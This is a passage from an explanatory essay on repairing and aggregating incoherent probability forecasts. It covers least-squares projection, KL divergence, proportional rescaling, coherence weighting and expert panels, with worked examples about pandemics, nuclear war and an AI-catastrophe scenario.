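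Li and colleagues warn that a system can look coherent just by answering close to 0 or 1, where there is little room for a gap. When Dragonevskiy trained a seven-billion-parameter model to avoid Dutch books, its incoherence fell almost to zero, but it also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on most questions. Experts who give every catastrophe a tiny probability will look coherent for the same reason.

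We also have less reason to expect the link from the poker study to hold here. Imagining more deals helps because everyone knows what is in a pack of cards. If forecasters have the wrong idea of how a catastrophe could happen, imagining more futures brings them closer to the wrong answer. Suppose two forecasters both picture a world in which a human-caused pandemic has a 0.1% chance, when the true chance is 5%. They estimate the chance of each of four outcomes, from no outbreak to a pandemic, as the Bayesian sampler describes, with β at 1 and a fresh set of imagined futures for each outcome. On average, the one who imagines ten futures each time gives totals of 117% and puts the pandemic at 8.4%. The one who imagines a thousand is much more coherent, with totals of 100.2%, but is further from the truth, putting the pandemic at 0.2%.

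A forecaster who calculates every answer from one bad model will pass any coherence check. Suppose a forecaster assumes that nuclear war has a 0.1% chance every year from 2027, and calculates a 2.4% chance of a war by the end of 2050, 7.1% for one by the end of 2100, 92.9% for no war by the end of 2100, and 4.9% for a war between 2051 and 2100 if there has been none before. These numbers are consistent with one another, as any others calculated from the same assumption would be. If the true chance is 1% a year, the chance of war is actually 21% by 2050 and 52% by 2100. A second forecaster judges each question separately and says 20% for war by 2050, 50% for war by 2100 and 55% for no war by 2100. These estimates are much closer to the true chances, but the last two sum to 105%, so the second forecaster would score worse than the first on any coherence measure.

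## Repairing one forecaster's numbers mathematically

If a forecaster's answers contradict each other and nobody can ask the forecaster again, an analyst can calculate a coherent set to replace them. The standard method is projection, in which the analyst chooses the coherent set closest to the original answers. The analyst has to know how the events are logically related but doesn't need an opinion about how likely any of them is.

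### Finding the nearest coherent answers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of a nuclear war by 2050 and a 6% chance of a nuclear war followed by a global famine. As in the table for the bookmaker's bets, the analyst lists the possible outcomes and marks each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, with the war first. No war is (0, 0), war without famine is (1, 0) and war followed by famine is (1, 1). (0, 1) is impossible because a war followed by a famine can't happen without a war.

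On a graph, these three outcomes are the corners of a triangle. A forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners, a result that *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) credits to de Finetti. The weights are the probabilities of the outcomes, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle, including its edges. With more questions, the triangle becomes a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in more dimensions. A shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays within it.

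The analyst then chooses a measure of distance. The usual choice is least squares, which turns the forecaster's answers q into the coherent answers p that minimise

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)².

The pair (4%, 6%) lies just outside the triangle, beside the edge where the two probabilities are equal. The nearest point on that edge is (5%, 5%). These probabilities are coherent, but they imply that a war would certainly cause a famine, which the forecaster never said.

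For a long questionnaire, the list of outcomes can become too large to handle. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, avoid this by repairing one small group of related answers at a time and cycling through the groups repeatedly. They designed the method to merge many people's forecasts, but it also works for one person's. It converges on answers that obey every rule the analyst included, though not always on those closest to the original answers.

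### Why the nearest answers score better

The table gives the total Brier penalty for the two war questions, meaning the sum of the squared gaps.

| Outcome | Original (4%, 6%) | Repaired (5%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| War without famine | 0.9252 | 0.9050 |
| War with famine | 1.8052 | 1.8050 |

The repaired answers do better in every row. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues mentioned earlier, for any incoherent set of answers there is a coherent set that scores better in every row, and no other set scores better than a coherent one in every row. The theorem holds for the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule that rewards honest answers in the same way. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extends it to rules that do more than add up a separate penalty for each question.

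The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that represents what happened. A line from the original forecast to the nearest coherent point meets the edge of the triangle at a right angle, and the whole triangle lies on the far side of that edge. The angle at the repaired point between the original forecast and any corner is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the original forecast's penalty then exceeds the repaired one's by at least the square of the distance moved (0.0002 here). The same argument works for any convex polytope.

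Other coherent sets may also beat the original. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 95% on one event and 55% on a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent answers are 75% and 75%, but 60% and 90% also score better than the original whatever happens. The nearest set has the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.08 compared with 0.035 for 60% and 90%.

The analyst can benefit from enforcing only some of the rules. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) notes that projecting forecasts onto a closed convex set never increases the squared error, provided the set contains every possible outcome. An analyst could correct only the complements this way, leaving the other contradictions alone, without increasing the total squared error.

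Projection can make an individual answer worse even when it improves the expected total score. Yuan and colleagues, who prefer repairs that use the forecaster's reasoning, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection worsens the first answer, which was exactly right. The expected total score still improves because the second answer was 20 percentage points too high and moves closer to the true chance.

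### What happens to a rare catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and survival a 95% chance. The two answers sum to 95.1%, so least squares adds 2.45 points to each, giving 2.55% and 97.45%. The total Brier penalty falls by 0.0012 whether or not the catastrophe happens, but the stated risk of catastrophe is now 25.5 times as high.

If there is no catastrophe, the penalty on the survival question falls from 0.0025 to 0.00065, while the penalty on the catastrophe question rises from 0.000001 to 0.00065. The theorem concerns only the sum of the two penalties. A better score on the survival question doesn't help someone who wants to know the risk of catastrophe.

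The analyst could instead divide both answers by their sum, which gives 0.105% and 99.895%. This proportional rescaling barely changes the stated risk, but it doesn't guarantee a better Brier score. If the catastrophe happens, the total penalty is 1.996, compared with 1.901 for the original answers. The only coherent pairs that score better than the original answers whether or not the catastrophe happens put its probability between 2.52% and 3.54%. A guaranteed improvement therefore requires raising the stated risk at least 25-fold.

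A guaranteed lower penalty for inaccuracy is a poor reason to raise a probability. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes a man who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but gives 20% to both heads and tails. Moving both answers to 50% cuts his penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. Konek quotes the philosopher Jim Joyce, who says that having better weather than Vostok in Antarctica does not recommend Churchill, Manitoba. The obvious repair is to leave heads at 20% and raise tails to 80%. His penalty would then be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but it would average 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the other repair.

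Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe the way this man knows his coin's chance of landing heads. If the true chance is below about 1.3%, the rescaled answers have the better expected Brier score, and if it is higher, the least-squares answers do. An analyst who chooses between the repairs on this basis has to judge how large the risk is, which was the forecaster's job.

### Choosing a distance

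Every measure of distance implies something about how the forecaster went wrong. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances are inconsistent. One of its approaches is to assume that the forecaster has coherent beliefs but reports them with errors. Tversky and Kahneman later argued against this assumption.

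On this view, least squares is the right method if the errors are independent, normally distributed and typically the same size, in percentage points, for every question. The assumption of equal size is hard to believe of a forecaster who answers 0.1%, because it means they could be 2.45 points out on that answer as easily as on the 95%.

Lindley and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that errors are the same size in log-odds, because people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than those near 50%. The forecaster has in effect given two estimates of the catastrophe, 0.1% directly and 5% implied by the 95% estimate for survival. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.72%.

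The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another common choice. It measures how much extra surprise a person should expect from using the probability q when the true probability is p. For a yes-or-no question it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Minimising the sum of this over both questions also gives 0.72%, and it guarantees a better total under the logarithmic scoring rule. Hess and Levine compare it with a reversed version, in which p and q swap places. That version gives 2.55% for these answers, the same as least squares. They show that the reversed version is the right choice if each answer is a frequency observed in independent trials. For example, a forecaster might run a model of the world 1,000 times and see one catastrophe, then run it another 1,000 times and see 950 survivals. Pooling the runs gives 51 catastrophes in 2,000, or 2.55%.

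Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that for the answers in a partition, minimising squared distance adds the same amount to each answer, while minimising generalised KL divergence multiplies each by the same factor. This proportional rescaling makes sense if the forecaster's answers are in the right proportion to one another and only their total is wrong.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three results (2.55%, 0.72% and 0.105%) to choose, because each scores better than the original answers, whatever happens, under some scoring rule that rewards honesty. For 0.105%, though, that rule has to be unusually asymmetric in how it treats events that happen and events that don't.

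Rescaling attributes almost all of the error to the survival answer, though it may look cautious because it barely changes small numbers. If the forecaster thought hard about survival and typed 0.1% carelessly, the 5% implied by the survival answer was the better estimate of the risk, and rescaling discards it.

Least squares can also make a risk disappear. In the next example, a forecaster's answers for three outcomes sum to 104%.

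| Outcome | Forecaster's answer | Least squares | KL divergence | Proportional rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.5% | 0% | 0.22% | 0.48% |
| A lesser catastrophe | 4.5% | 2.75% | 2.03% | 4.33% |
| Neither | 99% | 97.25% | 97.75% | 95.19% |

Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each answer would make the probability of extinction negative. The nearest coherent set therefore puts extinction at zero and takes the rest of the excess from the other two answers. A reader who saw only the repaired numbers would think the forecaster had ruled out extinction.

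The choice of method matters much less when no answer is close to 0 or 1. One of Lindley, Tversky and Brown estimated how another of them would die, giving 33% to heart failure, 27% to cancer, 23% to other diseases and 12% to unnatural causes, which sum to 95%. Least squares raises the chance of an unnatural death to 13.25%, and rescaling raises it to 12.6%. For the forecaster who gave 4% to war and 6% to war with famine, minimizing the KL divergence gives 4.9% for both, while least squares gives 5%.

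### Confidence weights

The analyst can also give some answers more weight than others by multiplying each squared change by a weight before adding them up. If the errors are independent, each weight in Lindley and colleagues' model is one divided by the variance of that answer's error. For the forecaster who gave 0.1% and 95%, the repaired risk is then a weighted average of 0.1% and 5%.

| Weight on the catastrophe answer, relative to the survival answer | Repaired risk |
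|---|---|
| One-tenth | 4.55% |
| Equal | 2.55% |
| 10 times | 0.55% |
| 100 times | 0.15% |
| 950 times | 0.105% |

The last row matches proportional rescaling, which is the same as least squares with weights inversely proportional to the answers. An analyst who rescales therefore treats the catastrophe answer as 950 times as trustworthy as the survival answer, probably without realising it.

A weight of 100 is reasonable for a forecaster who expects to be off by about 0.2 percentage points on catastrophe and 2 points on survival, because ten times the error means 100 times the variance. But the analyst should ask for these error estimates before anyone has seen that the probabilities conflict. Otherwise the analyst could choose weights to produce any result between 0.1% and 5%. Weighting also changes the theorem's guarantee to an improvement in the weighted total.

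The errors may not be independent either. A forecaster who remembers one answer while giving the other can repeat the same mistake, so averaging the two removes less error than it would if the errors were independent. Lindley and colleagues account for this by including the correlations between errors, but someone has to estimate those correlations too.

Even a perfect repair of this kind recovers only what the forecaster believes, which may differ from what an investigator should believe after hearing the forecast. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, an investigator initially gives an event a 50% probability and knows that a particular forecaster tends to be underconfident. When the forecaster says 82%, the investigator's best guess at the forecaster's real belief is 80%, but the investigator's own probability for the event should be 92%.

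### Repairing step probabilities

The geometric argument requires the set of coherent answers to be convex. The set for a scenario and its steps is not convex, because the product rule makes it a curved surface, and a straight line between two points on that surface can leave it. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 20% and 80%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. Both give the whole scenario 16%, so both are coherent. Their answers average to 50%, 50% and 16%, which is incoherent because two steps of 50% multiply to 25%.

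As a result, there may be more than one nearest set, and Lindley and colleagues warn that their justification for least squares then holds only approximately. The meaning of scoring better "whatever happens" is also unclear, because nobody can score the forecast for a later step if an earlier one never occurs.

An analyst can look for coherent probabilities close to the forecaster's answers. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on the first day, an 80% chance of rain on the second if it rains on the first, and a 20% chance of rain on both. The first two answers imply a 32% chance of rain on both days. Least squares adjusts the three answers to about 34.7%, 77.6% and 26.9%.

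The alternative is to work with cumulative probabilities, the chances of getting through the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each of these events includes the next, so the probabilities are coherent as long as they never rise, as in the chains of nested events that Yuan and colleagues study. The coherent answers again form a convex polytope, and the theorem applies. The weather forecaster's answers become 40% for rain on the first day, and both 32% and 20% for rain on both days. Least squares keeps the 40% and averages the other two to get 26%. But this implies a 65% chance of rain on the second day if it rains on the first, well below the 80% that the forecaster gave.

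*Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments* (Jones, 2011) handles conditional answers through the joint probabilities. If the second step has an 80% chance given the first, the chance of both must be 0.8 times the chance of the first. This condition is linear, which avoids the curved surface, as long as the analyst holds the 80% fixed.

Taking logarithms also straightens the surface, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The table shows three repairs to the numbers of AI Expert #9, the superforecaster who gave Carlsmith's whole scenario a probability of 15% but gave its steps probabilities that multiply to 0.41%. The cumulative repairs treat the 15% and the 0.41% as two equally trustworthy estimates of the last cumulative probability.

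| Probability | Forecaster's answer | Least squares on cumulative probabilities | Least squares on their log-odds | Least squares on logarithms of the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Step 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Step 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Step 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 89% |
| Step 5 | 15% | 24% | 15% | 34% |
| Step 6 | 10% | 100% | 64% | 22% |
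| **Whole scenario** | 15% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 6.7% |

Least squares on the cumulative probabilities raises the sixth step to 100%, although the forecaster gave it only 10%. The average of 15% and 0.41% is 7.7%, above the 4.1% chance of getting through the fifth step, so the repair has to raise the fifth cumulative probability until it equals the sixth. Least squares on the log-odds leaves the first five steps unchanged but raises the sixth to 64%.

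Working with logarithms of the original answers spreads the correction more evenly. This method would multiply every step by the same factor, but the first three reach 100% before the gap closes, so the last three must rise further. The forecaster ends up certain that people will build these systems and that aligning them will be much harder.

The two repairs give similar probabilities for the whole scenario, 6.5% and 6.7%, but they do so by changing different beliefs, so the similarity is not a sign that either figure is right.

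### Moving only part of the way

An analyst with a long questionnaire may be unable to remove every contradiction, or may not want to change the answers that much. De Bona and Staffel prove in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that, for suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, even for someone who remains incoherent.

One such way is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set. If the forecaster who gave 0.1% for catastrophe and 95% for survival moves halfway to the least-squares answers, the numbers become about 1.3% and 96.2%. This lowers the total Brier penalty by 0.0009 whether or not the catastrophe happens, which is three-quarters of the improvement from moving all the way. Even moving halfway raises the stated risk of catastrophe 13-fold.

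Reducing incoherence in some other way may not help. Suppose the forecaster raises the catastrophe answer from 0.1% to 4% and leaves survival at 95%. This shrinks the gap from 4.9 points to one. But if no catastrophe occurs, which is by far the likelier outcome on either answer, the total penalty rises from 0.0025 to 0.0041.

Konek objects that even a step in the approved direction can lead to worse decisions. The man who knows his coin would choose the better of two bets if he relied on his 20% for heads. After moving to 50% he would choose the worse one, although his accuracy has improved and a bookmaker can extract less from him. A government that pays for a safeguard only when the risk exceeds 1% could make the same mistake, because the halfway repair lifts its estimate above that threshold. If the 0.1% was right, the government would be paying to guard against a risk that is below its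 own threshold.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that when incoherent people update their beliefs in the Bayesian way, they can become more or less coherent depending on what they happen to learn. Suppose the forecaster with 0.1% and 95% gets evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, and updates the odds for each answer separately. The probability of catastrophe rises to 1% and that of survival falls to 65.5%, so the gap between their sum and 100% grows from 4.9 percentage points to 33.5. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would have shrunk the gap to half a point, though the forecaster's reasoning would have been no better or worse. Measured in log-odds, the conflict between the two answers stays the same size in both cases, which is a good reason to use that scale when checking whether a forecaster has become more coherent over time.

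## Combining experts who contradict themselves and each other

Experts who are each coherent can still be incoherent as a panel if they answer different questions. Experts on catastrophes often do. A virologist, for example, may be willing to judge the chance of a laboratory leak but not how governments would respond to it. In an example from Predd and colleagues, three experts each answer two of three questions.

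| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% |
| B | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
| A and B | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The panel's average probability for A and B together is twice its average for B alone, although no panelist made a mistake. Bob gave the conjunction 40%, which implies a probability of at least 40% for B, but he skipped the question about B. If he had answered it, the average for B would have been at least 20% and the contradiction would have disappeared.

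*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which reasonable ways of combining opinions on connected issues can produce inconsistent results. Adding more experts doesn't solve it if they choose which questions to answer, because the questions they skip depend on what they know and believe.

According to the 2008 paper *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. The average is then coherent, at least for plain probabilities. Averages of step probabilities can still conflict with the average for the whole scenario, as medians can.

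### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, set out to find one coherent set of probabilities that best represents a whole panel. Their coherent approximation principle extends projection from one forecaster to many. If qᵢⱼ is expert i's answer about event j, the analyst looks for the coherent probabilities pⱼ that minimise

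Σ (pⱼ − qᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum covers every answer that anyone gave. Skipped questions add nothing to it. For the panel above, the result is 67.5% for A and 15% for both B and the conjunction.

The analyst gets the same result by averaging the answers to each question and then projecting the averages, with each squared change weighted by the number of people who answered that question. Averages based on few answers therefore change the most. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a pandemic at 2% on average, and a tenth estimates only the chance of no pandemic, at 90%. The two figures add up to eight points less than 100%, so the principle adds 0.8 points to the first and 7.2 to the second, which raises the panel's estimate of the risk to 2.8%. This weighting is reasonable if the nine experts' errors are independent, but not if they all rely on the same mistaken model.

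### Repairing a few answers at a time

The exact calculation is NP-hard because it could be used to check whether a long list of complicated logical statements can all be true at once, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. An analyst could do this by inventing an expert who gives every statement a probability of 100%, then applying the principle to those answers. The answers all stay at 100% if and only if the statements are compatible.

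Predd and colleagues' faster algorithm repairs small groups of answers in turn. A group might be an event and its complement, or a conjunction and its two parts, so it never contains more than three events. For example, suppose a panel's averages are 2% for any pandemic, 94% for no pandemic and 6% for a human-caused pandemic, and the same number of people answered each question.

1. The first two should sum to 100%, so they become 4% and 96%.
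2. A human-caused pandemic can't be likelier than any pandemic, so 6% and 4% both become 5%.
3. The first pair now sums to 101%, so it becomes 4.5% and 95.5%.
4. The 5% and 4.5% for the two pandemic questions both become 4.75%.

Further rounds make smaller and smaller changes, and both pandemic figures settle at about 4.67%.

The algorithm enforces the rules only within each group, so contradictions that involve several groups can survive. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic will start in Africa, 50% for Asia and 50% for the Americas, and correctly gives a zero chance that it will start in any two of them. Each pair of continents passes its check, because two mutually exclusive events can each have a 50% chance. The three estimates are still inconsistent, because they sum to 150%. Adding a group for all three continents would fix this, but larger groups take longer to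 repair.

Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known. Each person had judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations of two events. The table shows average Brier scores. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

| Subject | People | Original answers | After repairing each person separately | Simple average | After repairing the whole panel together |
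|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| A basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing the whole panel's forecasts together beat simple averaging by 3% to 14%. Some improvement was mathematically guaranteed, so the test could only measure its size. The business students who forecast share prices did much worse before the repair than someone answering 50% to every question, and barely better afterwards.

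A second measure, which lacks this guarantee, is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Repairing each person's probabilities separately increased this difference in all five data sets (from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices), so removing people's own contradictions made their probabilities better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Repairing the panel together gave a smaller difference than separate repair in four of the five data sets.

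The algorithm took about ten seconds to combine the 1,598 share-price forecasts, while Osherson and Vardi's original method took hours. It lost little accuracy. When Predd and colleagues repaired each share-price forecaster's estimates separately, the exact calculation scored 0.272 and the faster one scored 0.273.

The largest test used nearly half a million probabilities from about 16,000 people who forecast events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tried two measures of credibility and gave more weight to people who seemed more credible. With either measure, the weighted algorithm was significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to run. But all the forecasts concerned one election, in which results in different states tend to move together,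 so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts about unrelated events.

### Giving coherent people more weight

An analyst can use people's contradictions to decide how much to trust them. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked 58 psychology students to judge the probability of four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set of statements was that the first man on the Moon was Neil Armstrong, that he was not Neil Armstrong, that he was Buzz Aldrin, and that he was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was either of them.

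The analyst first repairs each person's answers to a topic and records the distance d that they moved (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the person's weight is then

w = e^(−βd),

where the analyst chooses β. The panel's probability is the weighted average of the repaired answers. A coherent person has a weight of 1. If someone's chances for Armstrong and Aldrin sum to 30 points more than their chance for either, each of the three answers moves by 10 points and d is 0.17. Their weight is 0.84 if β is 1, 0.18 if β is 10 and practically zero if β is 100.

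Karvetski and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with an equally weighted average. The extra work for forecasters can be small. In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) needed only two additional judgements per question.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers and found that weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. They had repaired everyone's answers before comparing the averages, so this gain came only from the weights. The gain was larger when other topics separated the related statements. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100% however far apart the statements are. Someone who is guessing can easily keep the numbers consistent if the statements come together, but not if dozens of others come between them, so coherence then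 helps to identify the people who know the answer.

Weighting by coherence also favours people who are certain and wrong, since someone convinced that Aldrin was first on the Moon is as coherent as someone convinced that Armstrong was. Collins and colleagues found that strong weighting often pushed the panel's answer towards 0% or 100%. This usually helped because most of the confident students were right.

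People who answer 50% to everything look coherent when a statement is compared with its complement, because the two answers sum to 100%. So Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left complements out of the weights and instead compared the answers for Armstrong, Aldrin and "either", where three answers of 50% conflict because the first two should sum to the third.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from supplied statistics. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. However, four people had answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent, so they received high weights. With β at 100, panels of 100 did slightly worse than panels of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these four.

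### Do the weights work for catastrophes?

Coherence weights help less on questions other than those used to set them. Collins and colleagues got much smaller gains when they weighted each answer by the person's coherence on other topics, and almost none when related statements had appeared together. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, also found that the weights helped more on the questions used to set them than on unrelated ones. Past accuracy seems to be a steadier guide. In the tournaments studied in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their accuracy in another, though those seasons consisted of questions with known outcomes.

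An analyst can avoid carrying weights over from other questions by measuring coherence on the catastrophe questions themselves, but still has to assume that coherent people are more accurate about catastrophes. That assumption is plausible for questions about the Moon landing, where coherence can help identify the people who know the answer. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe in that way. Coherence can still identify people who handle probabilities carefully, as in the turtle problems, but those problems supplied all the necessary numbers, unlike catastrophe questions.

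The weights also penalise experts who answer each question afresh. Most of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report seem to have calculated their probability for the whole scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so they would get full weight. The five whose direct estimate clearly differed from that product would lose weight, although a separate estimate is more informative than a repeated multiplication. The table shows their weights if the analyst treats the two figures as estimates of the same probability and compares nothing else.

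| Forecaster | Product of steps | Direct estimate | Larger figure divided by smaller | Weight, β = 10 | Weight, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.41% | 15% | 37 | 0.36 | 0.00003 |
| AI Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

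The formula, like the guaranteed profit, measures gaps in percentage points, so AI Expert #10 keeps almost full weight even though one of their two figures is 20 times the other. Non-expert #6's figures differ by only a third, but this forecaster loses 94% of their weight when β is 100. Coherence weighting therefore favours people who give tiny probabilities, whether or not they know more, and tends to lower the panel's estimate of the risk. Measuring the gaps in log-odds would largely remove this bias, but it would not help the experts who answered afresh.

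Ho and Budescu (2020), in *Developing and validating a method of coherence-based judgment aggregation*, wrote a separate set of coherence questions for weighting experts. Using separate questions would avoid penalising experts for giving a fresh estimate of the catastrophe, but it would bring back the problem of applying weights from one set of questions to another.

### Experts who skip questions

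Someone who answers only one question can't contradict themselves, so coherence weighting gives them full weight. The unweighted principle has the opposite bias and gives more influence to experts who provide more answers. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 1% chance and survival 99%, and another gives catastrophe 11% and says nothing about survival. Under the unweighted principle, the combined estimate of the risk is 4.3%. If the second expert adds that survival has an 89% chance, which the 11% already implied, the estimate rises to 6%.

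Dividing each expert's squared changes by the number of answers they gave would solve the problem in this case but not in general. Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) gives an example with three outcomes. One expert gives them probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and the other gives the first two 20% and 60%, which leaves 20% for the third. The panel's probability for the third outcome is 15% if the second expert states that 20%, but 12.5% if they don't. Dividing by the number of answers only raises the 12.5% to 13.3%. Pettigrew's *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (2022) proves that the principle has this fault for every smooth measure of distance.

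Pettigrew proposes filling in any probabilities that an expert's answers already imply before combining them with other experts' answers. This works well for complements, but the answers often leave several values possible. To state a group's opinion, as in a textbook or a jointly written paper, Pettigrew recommends filling the gaps with the least opinionated probabilities that fit the answers.

Filling in an expert's missing probabilities with the least opinionated values would be a bad way to estimate rare catastrophes. Suppose an expert says only that there is a 70% chance of no human-caused outbreak. The remaining 30% must cover an outbreak without an emergency, an emergency without a pandemic, and a pandemic. The least opinionated choice divides it equally, which gives the pandemic 10%. The invented expert who answered every pandemic question also gave 70% to no outbreak, but only 1%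 to a pandemic. It would be safer to leave the missing probabilities blank and report how many experts answered.

### Repair first or average first?

If all the experts answer every question, the analyst can repair each person's answers and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew shows that the order can matter, using two influenza experts who estimate the probability that the next pandemic will occur in a particular year. Amira gives 50% to a pandemic that year and 10% to its complement, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Least squares changes Amira's probability for the pandemic to 70% and Benito's to 30%, while proportional rescaling gives 83% and 25%.

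The table shows the panel's probability for the pandemic if both experts count equally. The geometric average multiplies the two experts' answers and takes the square root, then rescales the results to sum to 100%.

| Average | Repair | Repair first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least squares | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Proportional rescaling | 54.2% | 50% |
| Geometric | Proportional rescaling | 56.4% | 56.4% |
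| Geometric | Least squares | 50% | 56.4% |

Repairing the experts' probabilities before averaging them gives the same answer as averaging first if the analyst pairs least squares with the ordinary average, or proportional rescaling with the geometric average. Repairing and averaging in a single step also gives that answer for both pairs. Pettigrew proves that, for a partition, no other distance in a broad family produces these matching answers with either average.

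Pettigrew argues for using a matched pair because otherwise the analyst has to choose an order, and may have no good reason for the choice. One possible reason to average first is that if the experts judged each question separately, without considering how the questions were related, the analyst should also keep them separate for as long as possible. Pettigrew finds this reason weak because failing to consider the questions together caused the contradictions.

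Different matched pairs can give very different results. Suppose one expert gives a pandemic 0.1% and no pandemic 95%, and another gives 10% and 80%. Least squares with the ordinary average puts the risk at 8.8%, whereas rescaling with the geometric average puts it at 1.1%. Each pair gives the same result whether we make the probabilities sum to 100% before or after averaging, so we can't use that test to choose between them.

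The form of the questionnaire is one reason to prefer least squares. Catastrophe surveys rarely ask about a single partition, since they usually include broader and narrower versions of the same event. Pettigrew shows that least squares and the ordinary average still agree for such questions, but that natural extensions of the geometric method can give different answers.

Even when experts estimate both an event and its complement, an analyst should check each expert's answers for contradictions before averaging them, because averaging can hide the contradictions. Suppose one expert gives a pandemic a probability of 1% and no pandemic 89%, while another gives 11% and 99%. The averages are 6% and 94%, which sum to 100%, so the panel looks coherent even though one expert's answers sum to 90% and the other's to 110%.

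## What repair can lose, and how to keep the expert's judgement

AI Expert #9, the superforecaster who gave Carlsmith's scenario a 15% chance, gave its six steps probabilities that multiply to 0.41%. An analyst can make the two agree by trusting the steps and replacing the 15% with 0.41%, or by trusting the 15% and raising the steps. If the first three steps are unchanged, the last three must average about 60%, although the forecaster gave them 40%, 15% and 10%. The earlier compromise on a logarithmic scale puts the whole scenario at 6.7% but sets the first three steps to 100%.

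These three sets of answers are all coherent, so the analyst can't choose between them by arithmetic alone. The analyst could also change nothing. The right choice depends on why the forecaster gave each number. If the 15% includes routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's steps, replacing it with 0.41% would delete almost all of the risk the forecaster saw. But the forecaster also gave 15% to the fifth step and may have entered that figure again by mistake, in which case 0.41% is the better estimate.

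### Why the numbers conflict

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An expert types 5% instead of 0.5% | Ask the expert to confirm the number |
| Misread question | An expert gives the overall chance of reaching a step, not the chance given the earlier steps | Explain the question and ask it again |
| Missing route | The direct answer includes routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out | Keep both numbers and add a question about the other routes |
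| Poor conditioning | An expert judges a late step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened | Describe the world after the earlier steps, then ask about that step again |
| Rounding | An expert enters three risks of 0.4% as 0% each and their total as 1% | Accept decimals, and ignore gaps that rounding can explain |
| Indecision | An expert finds 1% and 10% equally reasonable | Report a range |

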